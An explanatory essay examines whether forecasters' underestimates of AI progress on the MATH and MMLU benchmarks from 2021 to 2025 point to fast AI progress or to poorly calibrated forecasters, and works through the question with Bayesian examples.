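# Beaten forecasts of AI capability: evidence for short timelines, or for poorly calibrated forecasters?

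## What was forecast, and what counts as a miss?

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the score that the best system will reach on a given test by a given date. In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score on a hard mathematics test one year later. They expected 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%, according to a note to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Such a miss could mean that AI is advancing fast and that very powerful systems may arrive sooner than most people think, or that these forecasters were poor at forecasting AI. Both may be partly true, and how much weight each explanation deserves depends first on what the forecasters had to predict and what counts as a miss.

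### The two tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached on it by a given date. The 2021 contest covered four benchmarks, and most of the later argument concerns two of them, MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt co-authored both.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wanted to test problem-solving, which involves analysing a problem, choosing a promising approach from many and chaining the steps together. They contrast this with routine calculation, which language models could already do. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and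 the solver must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. A program checks each answer against the correct one, ignoring trivial differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. Because the system must produce the answer itself rather than choose from a list of options, guessing scores close to zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and worked by hand. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who got 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost his marks through arithmetic errors. These scores are a rough yardstick, since each problem is worth five percentage points. Kelsey Piper and her co-author, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suppose that most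 college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. They may be right, but only one of the six students scored below half.

The language models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The highest score came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that had extra training on mathematical text. The largest GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but no such extra training, and it scored 5.2%.

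MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, drawn mostly from practice exams and course material. Each question has four options. In an easy one, the test-taker must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, choosing from 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). In a harder one, from law, the test-taker must decide whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a hermit's warning sign, drives towards the house and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The options give different legal reasons for a yes or a no, so guessing the outcome correctly is not enough.

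Random guessing on MMLU yields 25%. Untrained people whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online got 34.5%. They estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where an exam had such data and an educated guess where it had none. The best models in 2020 were UnifiedQA, a system trained on other question-answering datasets, at 48.9%, and the largest GPT-3 at 43.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

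A percentage point therefore represents a different amount of progress on each test. On MMLU the useful scale runs from 25% to about 90%, and GPT-3 had already covered 19 of those 65 points at the start. On MATH the scale begins near zero, and the models' scores were only slightly above that.

### What a forecaster of records has to predict

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the highest accuracy that anyone would have credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Such a record stays flat until a team publishes a better result, then jumps. Forecasters therefore had to predict both what AI systems could do and which experiments researchers would run. One lesson Steinhardt lists is that an obvious improvement may be publicly known and still leave the record unchanged, because nobody has tried it on the test yet.

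The rules of the question decide which results count. Steinhardt left one technique out of the MATH record because it relied on training data that the rules did not allow. Readers of his post disagreed about whether to count a system that writes and runs code. One objected that the original competitions forbid calculators, and that a short script can try a thousand candidate answers instead of reasoning as a student must. Another replied that banning tools makes little sense for a machine that is itself a computer. A forecaster who is right about AI can still miss by misjudging such a rule.

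### Reading a probabilistic forecast

Serious forecasters give a spread of possible outcomes with a probability for each part of it. Steinhardt, in *Forecasting AI overview*, calls this a hallmark of the discipline and tells readers to expect ranges rather than definitive answers. An invented example shows how to read one. Suppose that the best score on some test is 20% today, and a forecaster gives this distribution for the best score next summer:

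| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th (median) | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 22% | 27% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% |

The forecast's median is 30%, meaning the forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to be higher or lower. The 90% range runs from 22% to 45%, with a 5% chance of a score on each side. The actual score's percentile is the probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below it. A score of 35% would fall at the 75th percentile, which is unsurprising because the forecaster gave a one in four chance to a score at least that high. A score of 55% would fall at the 99th percentile.

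A beaten forecast is one whose median the actual result exceeded. Even an ideal forecaster's median is beaten half the time, so evidence of error has to come from how far into the tail of the forecast the result fell. The opening figures, a median forecast of 12.7% and a result of 50.3%, therefore don't show how serious the miss was. If the forecaster had given a 90% range of 7% to 60%, the result would have fallen inside it.

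### Two faults that share a name

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events he gives a 70% chance happen, and about 90% of his 90% ranges contain the result. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety checks his calibration on 964 forecasts across 139 questions, and even with that many he concludes only tentatively that he may slightly overestimate how likely events are.

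People who call a forecaster "miscalibrated" may mean either of two faults. Directional bias is a tendency to miss on the same side, which for AI would usually mean expecting too little progress. Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, so that results fall outside them too often, above or below. Steinhardt distinguishes the two when he grades other forecasters. He describes one group as probably overconfident in the tails, although its medians were close to his own, and another as probably underpredicting progress systematically. He also thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

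A single miss cannot show whether a forecaster is biased or overconfident. Suppose the real score in the invented example is 50%, at roughly the 97th percentile of the forecast. If the forecaster is biased, he should have moved the whole distribution up by 15 points, to a median of 45% and a range of 37% to 60%. If he is overconfident, he should have kept the median at 30% and widened the range to 20% to 60%. The result falls well within both ranges. He may also have done nothing wrong, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a result that high about three times in a hundred. Weighing these explanations requires a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one of them than under another.

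More questions would help distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident or biased one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about ten results above their median and about two outside their 90% ranges. An overconfident forecaster would also see about ten above the median, but perhaps eight outside the ranges, some high and some low. A biased forecaster might see 17 above the median. An unbiased forecaster would see 17 or more by luck in only about one in 800 sets of 20 questions.

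That calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI benchmarks often are not. One strong new model can raise the record on several tests at once, so two misses in the same year may tell us little more than one. Records also cannot fall, so the lowest possible result is today's score. In the example, that is only two points below the forecaster's range, while a result above the range can miss by tens of points. Overconfidence about a record will therefore produce its largest errors on the high side, where it is easy to mistake for bias. Counting the results above and below the median is a safer way to check for bias than looking at the size of the worst miss.

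### Who forecasts, and how they earn their scores

The 2021 contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a forecast, and its "community prediction" combines all the forecasts on a question. Some of its most experienced users also work for Metaculus as "pro forecasters".

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accuracy. The term goes back to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to material quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second. The tournament's questions mostly concerned geopolitics over fairly short periods, and success on them may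 not carry over to machine learning. Writers also use the term loosely. Piper and her co-author call the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters throughout, and Steinhardt does so now and then, although taking part in a paid contest on Hypermind doesn't prove a strong record.

Domain experts are people with professional knowledge of the field, here usually AI researchers. Steinhardt admits that when he first judged what they expected, he was thinking of informal hallway conversations. He puts more trust in the numerical forecasts they give formally, with some money at stake.

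Platforms try to encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. The best-known example for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. A forecaster who states probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If they believe the probability is p, their expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). They cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.27 if they say 95%. For a quantity such as a test score, a similar rule can reward forecasters for the probability they placed close to the actual result. A narrow range then scores better than a wide one if it contains the result and much worse if it does not.

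Scores like these are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that always being right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, and that whether 85% accuracy is good depends on how hard the questions were.

### From test scores to timelines

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when it arrives, and a timeline is short if it puts much of the probability in the next few years. A timeline has the same parts as the table above, with years in place of scores. For instance, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a median year, the 25th and 75th percentile years, and the crowd's probability of a date after 2199. That question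 is about general AI, which is related to transformative AI but different, so a date for one should not be used as a date for the other.

Forecasts of benchmark scores, such as those on mathematics tests, can be checked every summer, but a forecast of when AI will bring about an industrial revolution can't be checked until it happens or the predicted date passes. If forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks, they may also be underestimating progress toward an industrial revolution.

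Some researchers also think the tests measure abilities on which the arrival of transformative AI depends. Hendrycks and colleagues chose mathematics to test general problem-solving, a skill useful far outside competitions. Others point to AI's effect on AI research, since systems that do well on technical benchmarks might help build their successors faster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* defends a survey of benchmark forecasts on such grounds, and argues that if this view is even partly right, the questions touch some of the most consequential topics about AI's future.

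Doubts about whether benchmarks measure what models can do are older than the forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because models had matched or passed human scores on two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release, yet remained well below people in their overall command of language. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks did not reflect what the models could actually do. Piper and her co-author, on Planned Obsolescence, think that greatly underestimating near-term progress could be very risky, and they want researchers to register forecasts of what language models will be able to do in the real world as well as on tests.

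## How far off were the forecasts of MATH and MMLU?

### The contest of 2021

Steinhardt's research group accepted forecasts for its contest on Hypermind from August to the end of September 2021. Besides the four benchmarks, the contest had two questions on the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The prizes came to $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six subjects. The total for each forecast year rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people entered probability distributions, which Hypermind merged into a crowd forecast.

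Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 consists of short videos of people handling objects, and the system has to name the action. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 uses small photographs that an attacker has slightly altered to fool the system, and the score is the share it still labels correctly. Steinhardt counts the last test as a measure of robustness, and therefore of safety, while the other three measure capability.

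In August 2021 the highest score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd expected it to reach 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The pace startled Steinhardt, who wrote at the time that a system solving half of the problems would impress him, and that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He decided to assume that the forecasters were right. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

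### The results of June 2022

By 30 June 2022 the record on MATH was 50.3%, about four times the forecast. On MMLU the record was 67.5%, against a crowd forecast of 57.1%, and on Something Something v2 it was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. Progress fell short of the forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10, where the record was 66.6% and the forecast was 70.4%.

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, far out in the upper tail. The two vision results fell towards the edges of their distributions, but the crowd had given those regions reasonable probability. A well-calibrated forecaster with four independent questions would see two or more results outside the 90% ranges about one time in twenty. Three of the four results were above the median, but this is weaker evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin give three or more heads 31% of the time.

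Steinhardt was somewhat worried that capabilities had advanced faster than forecast and robustness more slowly. One robustness test in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern. Still, these forecasters did not underestimate everything in machine learning, and their serious errors were on the two tests of language models.

Those two errors came about in different ways. The MMLU record rose in steps, which Steinhardt lists in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, scored 60.0% in December 2021, passing the crowd's forecast for the following June about ten weeks after entries closed. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022.

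The record on MATH stayed at about 7% until 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, when Google published the results of Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical writing. People told Steinhardt that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the record would have been almost six points below the forecast, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their underestimate would then have shown up a year later, for which they had forecast 21%.

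The gap of 37.6 points in June 2022 therefore depends heavily on one publication date. The crowd's forecasts for later years give a steadier measure. Four years ahead, the crowd expected a score of about 50% in the summer of 2025, but Google reported one three years earlier, in the summer of 2022. The MATH record rose by 43.4 points in the first year, where the crowd had expected 5.8. On MMLU the gain was a little more than twice what the crowd expected, a much smaller error but also outside the 90% range. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, a talk to a workshop on mathematical reasoning in AI, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress on MATH had been much faster than the forecasters predicted.

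### Lifland and Samotsvety on MATH

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, entered the contest and published his forecasts with his reasons. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about how fast AI would advance. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset and doubted that systems would improve on it by 2025 as much as the crowd projected. He also thought Steinhardt trusted the crowd too readily, given that anyone could enter.

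After the 2022 result, Steinhardt cited Lifland's forecast as further evidence of surprise, saying that 50.3% was an even greater outlier under Lifland's forecast than under the crowd's. But the chart he showed was for a different question. Lifland supplied the correct one, said it was hardly more flattering, and called his prediction quite poor. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but Lifland did not think this explained his miss on MATH. He gave a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with better software.

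Steinhardt had also paid the team Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast, choosing it for its track record and particular interest in AI. Samotsvety thought there was about a one in four chance that the MATH record would reach 50.3% by 2026. The record reached 50.3% in 2022.

Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of reaching 50.3% by 2026. A record cannot fall, so the team would have had to give a lower chance of reaching it by June 2022, probably much lower. How much lower depends on how the team spread its probability over the years in between. Steinhardt says only that the result was presumably much further into the tail for 2022.

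### The forecasts for June 2023

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to make numerical forecasts. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group forecasting the MATH and MMLU records for 30 June 2023, then published the reasoning and the probabilities.

For MATH, he estimated the June 2023 record in several ways. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022, and at that rate it would have reached 85.1%. On other benchmarks, however, gains had usually slowed after a sudden early jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of its former speed, which gave 71%. A separate estimate, based on a list of improvements that researchers could plausibly make, also gave 71%.

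He then estimated the chance of a year without a major advance. He counted six papers since the beginning of 2019 that presented language models with broad record-setting results, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the rate of papers aimed specifically at mathematics at about 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither kind appearing would be 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because a year with few papers of one kind would probably have few of the other, and because the makers of a new language model might not test it on MATH.

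These considerations gave him a median of 71%. He then saw that the Metaculus crowd had a median of 74% and moved his own to 73%. His final distribution put a 10% chance on a score below 55% and a 10% chance on one above 90%.

For MMLU he relied more on the trend, because more groups had worked on the test and progress had been steadier. He noticed that Minerva scored 75.0% on the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, while the record-holder, Chinchilla, scored 54.9%. A model that combined the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and reach 74.2%. Adding a year of somewhat slower progress gave him 85%, and adding a more cautious estimate of other improvements gave him 79.2%. He settled on a median of 82%, with a quarter of the probability below 77% and a quarter above 89%.

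On 30 June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, set by OpenAI researchers with a specially trained version of GPT-4. The MMLU record was 86.4%, set by GPT-4 itself. *AI forecasting two years in*, in which Steinhardt graded the forecasts, puts the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median was 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus did slightly better. Its crowd had a median of 74% on MATH and one close to his on MMLU, and was a little more optimistic overall.

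Both Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated progress on MATH in 2023, though it was the benchmark that had embarrassed forecasters most a year earlier. The common summary that every forecaster underestimated AI again that year is therefore wrong.

This success deserves some caution, because it covers only two questions, as Steinhardt himself points out, and his forecast was not independent of the Metaculus forecast. He had adjusted his towards the crowd's, though his first version would have done at least as well on MATH, since its median of 71% was nearer to the result. He also judged which results counted, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". His judgement affected the MATH record, because he excluded a technique that used disallowed training data and added about ten points. If he had counted it, the record would have been nearly 80%, at roughly the 68th percentile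 of his forecast. He would still have been well calibrated, but he would have erred on the low side on both tests.

Hypermind's forecasters did worse than Steinhardt overall, although they had until 14 August 2022, a month longer than he gave himself, and could have read his published reasoning. In mid-July their median for MATH was 64.1%, and Steinhardt scores that forecast above his own because its range was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU, though, their median was 72.5%, and the result of 86.4% fell far outside their distribution.

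Steinhardt had objected to that MMLU median, which was lower than the 74.2% achievable by combining the strengths of two existing models, before the result was known. One participant in the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

Over the two years, Steinhardt graded six of Hypermind's crowd forecasts. Three of the results fell outside the expected range, all on the high side. A well-calibrated crowd answering six independent questions would miss three or more about one time in sixty. The questions were not fully independent, so the true probability is somewhat higher. But the 2023 miss on MMLU is harder to excuse than the 2022 miss on MATH, because by then the forecasters had seen the MATH result.

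### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran at about the same time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other pages from the institute reverse those numbers, but the difference doesn't affect the results.

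The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts on their own. Superforecasters and experts next discussed the questions online in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides debated the questions and forecast again. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. It also rewarded participants for written arguments that improved others' forecasts.

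The questions included the MATH and MMLU records in 2024 and 2030. The median participant submitted initial forecasts in July 2022, within weeks of Minerva's result, and final ones in October, so the forecasts give an unusually clear view of how people reacted to the MATH surprise. In the initial stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the existing record of 50.3%, with about two years to go. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and thinks some may have run out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, though Steinhardt adds that they may have known about Minerva when they answered.

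By the final stage, the superforecasters had revised their MATH forecast upward. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's 2022 results as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts ended with a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt forecast the same quantity at about the same time, with almost the same median (80.7%) but an upper tail that extended further, to 97.5%.

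In August 2023, before the 2024 questions had resolved, he used the newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU record would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. From this he judged that the experts were probably overconfident and the superforecasters were probably biased towards predicting too little progress.

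The Forecasting Research Institute published its own assessment, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in September 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. It reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of understanding long passages. It also covers a question on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

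| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary does not explain how it calculated these probabilities. Each benchmark figure must be the chance of a range of scores, since the probability of an exact score such as 91.3% would not be useful. The most natural reading is that it is the chance of a score at least as high as the one systems reached. It could also be the chance of a score within some bracket around that one. A low figure would then be weaker evidence of a bad forecast, since even a perfect forecast gives a modest probability to any narrow bracket.

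The experts' final forecast casts some doubt on the 21.4% probability. If their 95th percentile for MATH was 95%, a result with a 21.4% chance of being equalled or beaten would be well below that score. Yet Barnett (2021) put almost the same question to Metaculus users in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the answer for 1 January 2025 was 94.8%. The tournament may have stopped counting earlier or applied stricter rules about eligible systems. The institute may also have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, which can give a higher figure than a combined forecast because a few people with very high expectations pull the average up.

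If the figures are the chances of a score at least that high, they are less dramatic than the 2022 result. A probability of 9.3% puts the MATH score near the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster would see a score that high on about one question in eleven, and it would fall inside a 90% range. The experts gave the MMLU outcome a 25% chance, which puts it at the 75th percentile of their forecast and makes it unsurprising. The QuALITY result hardly surprised them either. The olympiad is the only question on which a group was far off, with a probability of 2.3%, or about one chance in 43.

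The misses are more informative together than separately, because all eight probabilities in the table are below 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate chances, about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the outcomes always went together, it would be the chance of the least likely one, about one in 12 for the experts and one in 43 for the superforecasters. The outcomes were plainly not independent, and the true figures lie somewhere between these two pairs, probably nearer the second.

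Even under the assumption most favorable to them, the superforecasters were noticeably wrong about AI. The experts did better, and their errors could be the result of moderately bad luck. Their advantage was specific to the AI questions. Across all resolved questions, which included renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Participants did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

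### The forecasts side by side

The table below lists the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, along with those for the other benchmarks and the olympiad for comparison. A dash means that the forecasters' published record gives only a probability or a percentile, not the score or median itself. For the XPT, the last column assumes that the institute's figures are the chances of a result at least as high as the actual one.

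| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Question | Median forecast | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | Aug–Sept 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% range |
| Hypermind crowd | Aug–Sept 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| Hypermind crowd | Aug–Sept 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the median, inside the 90% range |
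| Hypermind crowd | Aug–Sept 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below the median, inside the 90% range |
| Lifland | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | – | 50.3% | Above the 95th percentile |
| Samotsvety | Before July 2022 | MATH, 2026 | – | 50.3% by June 2022 | About the 75th percentile, four years early |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% | 66th percentile |
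| Metaculus crowd | July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 69.6% | Below the median, well inside the range |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | About 82% | 86.4% | Above the median, well inside the range |
| Hypermind crowd | July–Aug 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | Above the median, inside the range |
| Hypermind crowd | July–Aug 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Far above the range |
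| XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | MATH, 2024 | – | – | About the 91st percentile |
| XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | MMLU, 2024 | – | – | About the 93rd percentile |
| XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | QuALITY | – | – | About the 80th percentile |
| XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | Olympiad gold | – | July 2025 | 2.3% chance |
| XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | MATH, 2024 | 80% | – | About the 79th percentile |
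| XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | MMLU, 2024 | – | – | About the 75th percentile |
| XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | QuALITY | – | – | About the 57th percentile |
| XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | Olympiad gold | – | July 2025 | 8.6% chance |

Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the ceiling for either test to measure much further progress. The MATH record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, and GPT-4 was already within four points of the estimated expert score on MMLU in 2023.

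## How can a surprise be divided between fast progress and poor forecasters?

The MATH score of June 2022 was above the crowd's 95th percentile, in a range the crowd had given a 5% chance. How strongly this supports fast progress depends on whether 5% was also the chance of such a result if AI was advancing slowly. Suppose someone assumes it was, and thinks fast progress would have made the result certain. The result is then 20 times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress. If they started out 30% confident that progress is fast, their odds go from 3 to 7 to 60 to 7, or about 90%.

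That reasoning misreads the 5%, which was the crowd's overall probability of the result, across all possible rates of AI progress. The probability would be different if progress were known to be slow, and the crowd never stated that number.

### What the 5% measures

Forecasters who predict a test score do not know how fast AI is advancing, so their forecast averages over fast and slow progress. Suppose the crowd also gives fast progress a 30% chance. Let a be the chance of a result above the forecast's 95th percentile if progress is fast, and b the chance if progress is slow. Then 0.3a + 0.7b must equal 5%.

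If b is 5%, as the tempting argument assumes, a must also be 5%, and the result is no evidence about pace. For the result to favour fast progress, b has to be below 5% and a above it. But a cannot exceed 16.7%, because 0.3 × 16.7% is already the full 5%. A plausible pair is 12% for a and 2% for b. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 72%, a large increase but still well short of 90%.

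Even 72% depends on the crowd having been right to say 5%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point about scientific reports on catastrophic risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

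P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Ord and his co-authors say this correction matters mostly when the stated probability is very low. A result at a forecast's 75th percentile therefore casts little doubt on the forecaster, while a result far beyond the 95th casts a lot.

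### Two unknowns

Philosophers call this difficulty the Quine–Duhem problem. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, so when the prediction fails, logic alone does not show which of them is false. Here the theory is that AI is advancing slowly, and an auxiliary assumption is that the forecasters are competent.

The usual Bayesian answer is to assign probabilities to both fast progress and poor forecasting, then update them together. Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), argues that the standard version of this answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offers another. His objection matters here because how the surprise is divided will depend on probabilities that someone has to choose.

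The two unknowns are the pace of AI and the quality of the forecasters. "Fast" has to refer to AI progress in general, since otherwise a high score on the test would be fast progress by definition. Forecasters are "sound" if their probabilities are about as good as the available information allows, and "poor" if they are biased, overconfident or careless. The result is a "miss" if it falls above the crowd's 95th percentile. Four probabilities then describe how likely a miss is:

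| | AI is advancing fast | AI is advancing slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters are sound | a | b |
| Forecasters are poor | c | d |

Let s be the probability that the forecasters are sound, and assume that their quality is independent of the pace of AI. The likelihood ratio for fast progress is the average chance of a miss in the left column divided by the average chance in the right column:

(s·a + (1 − s)·c) / (s·b + (1 − s)·d).

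The ratio is a/b if s is 1 and c/d if s is 0. So someone who trusts the forecasters completely and someone who doesn't trust them at all will draw different conclusions about AI from the same miss, even if they agree on all four probabilities.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Before the result, the probability that progress is fast is 30%, and the probability that the forecasters are poor is 50%. If the forecasters are sound, the chance of a miss is 12% when progress is fast and 2% when it is slow, as in the earlier calculation. If the forecasters are poor, the chance is 50% when progress is fast and 30% when it is slow.

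| Combination | Before the result | Chance of a miss | Product | After one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasters, fast AI | 15% | 12% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Sound forecasters, slow AI | 35% | 2% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Poor forecasters, fast AI | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 36.6% |
| Poor forecasters, slow AI | 35% | 30% | 10.5% | 51.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.5% | 100% |

Each product is the probability of the combination multiplied by the chance of a miss under it. Dividing each product by their total, 20.5%, gives the last column. Adding up the relevant rows gives a 45% probability of fast progress, up from 30%, and an 88% probability that the forecasters are poor, up from 50%.

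The miss is evidence for both fast progress and poor forecasters, but it is much stronger evidence for poor forecasters. The probability of a miss is 31% if progress is fast and 16% if it is slow, a ratio of about 1.9. It is 36% if the forecasters are poor and 5% if they are sound, a ratio of 7.2. After the miss, the most likely combination is poor forecasters and slow progress, at 51%.

Anyone who had these doubts about the crowd should have put the total chance of a result above its 95th percentile at 20.5%, or about one in five, while the crowd itself put it at one in twenty.

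A good track record changes what a miss implies about both AI and the forecasters. If the forecasters had started with a 10% chance of being poor, the same miss would raise the probability of fast progress to 59% and the probability that they were poor to 44%. A miss is therefore stronger evidence of fast progress when the forecasters have a good reputation, as long as they earned it on similar questions.

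### Explaining away

If we learned for certain after the miss that the forecasters were sound, the probability of fast progress would be 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7), or 72%. If we learned that they were poor, it would be 7.5 / (7.5 + 10.5), or 42%. The 45% in the worked example is a weighted average of the two, and it is close to 42% because the forecasters are probably poor.

Before the result, learning how good the forecasters were would not have changed an estimate of the pace of AI progress, since the two were independent. After a miss, learning that the forecasters were poor gives less reason to infer fast progress from it. Similarly, rain and a garden sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who sees a wet pavement and then learns that the sprinkler was on has less reason to think it rained. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*,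 describe how confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others.

Details unrelated to AI, such as whether the contest paid forecasters enough or its software let them enter wide ranges, therefore affect how much of the MATH miss is left for fast progress to explain.

In this example, explaining away never turns the miss into evidence against fast progress. Even if the forecasters were certainly poor, the miss would raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to 42%, because poor forecasters miss 50% of the time when progress is fast and 30% when it isn't. That is a ratio of 1.7, compared with 6 for sound forecasters.

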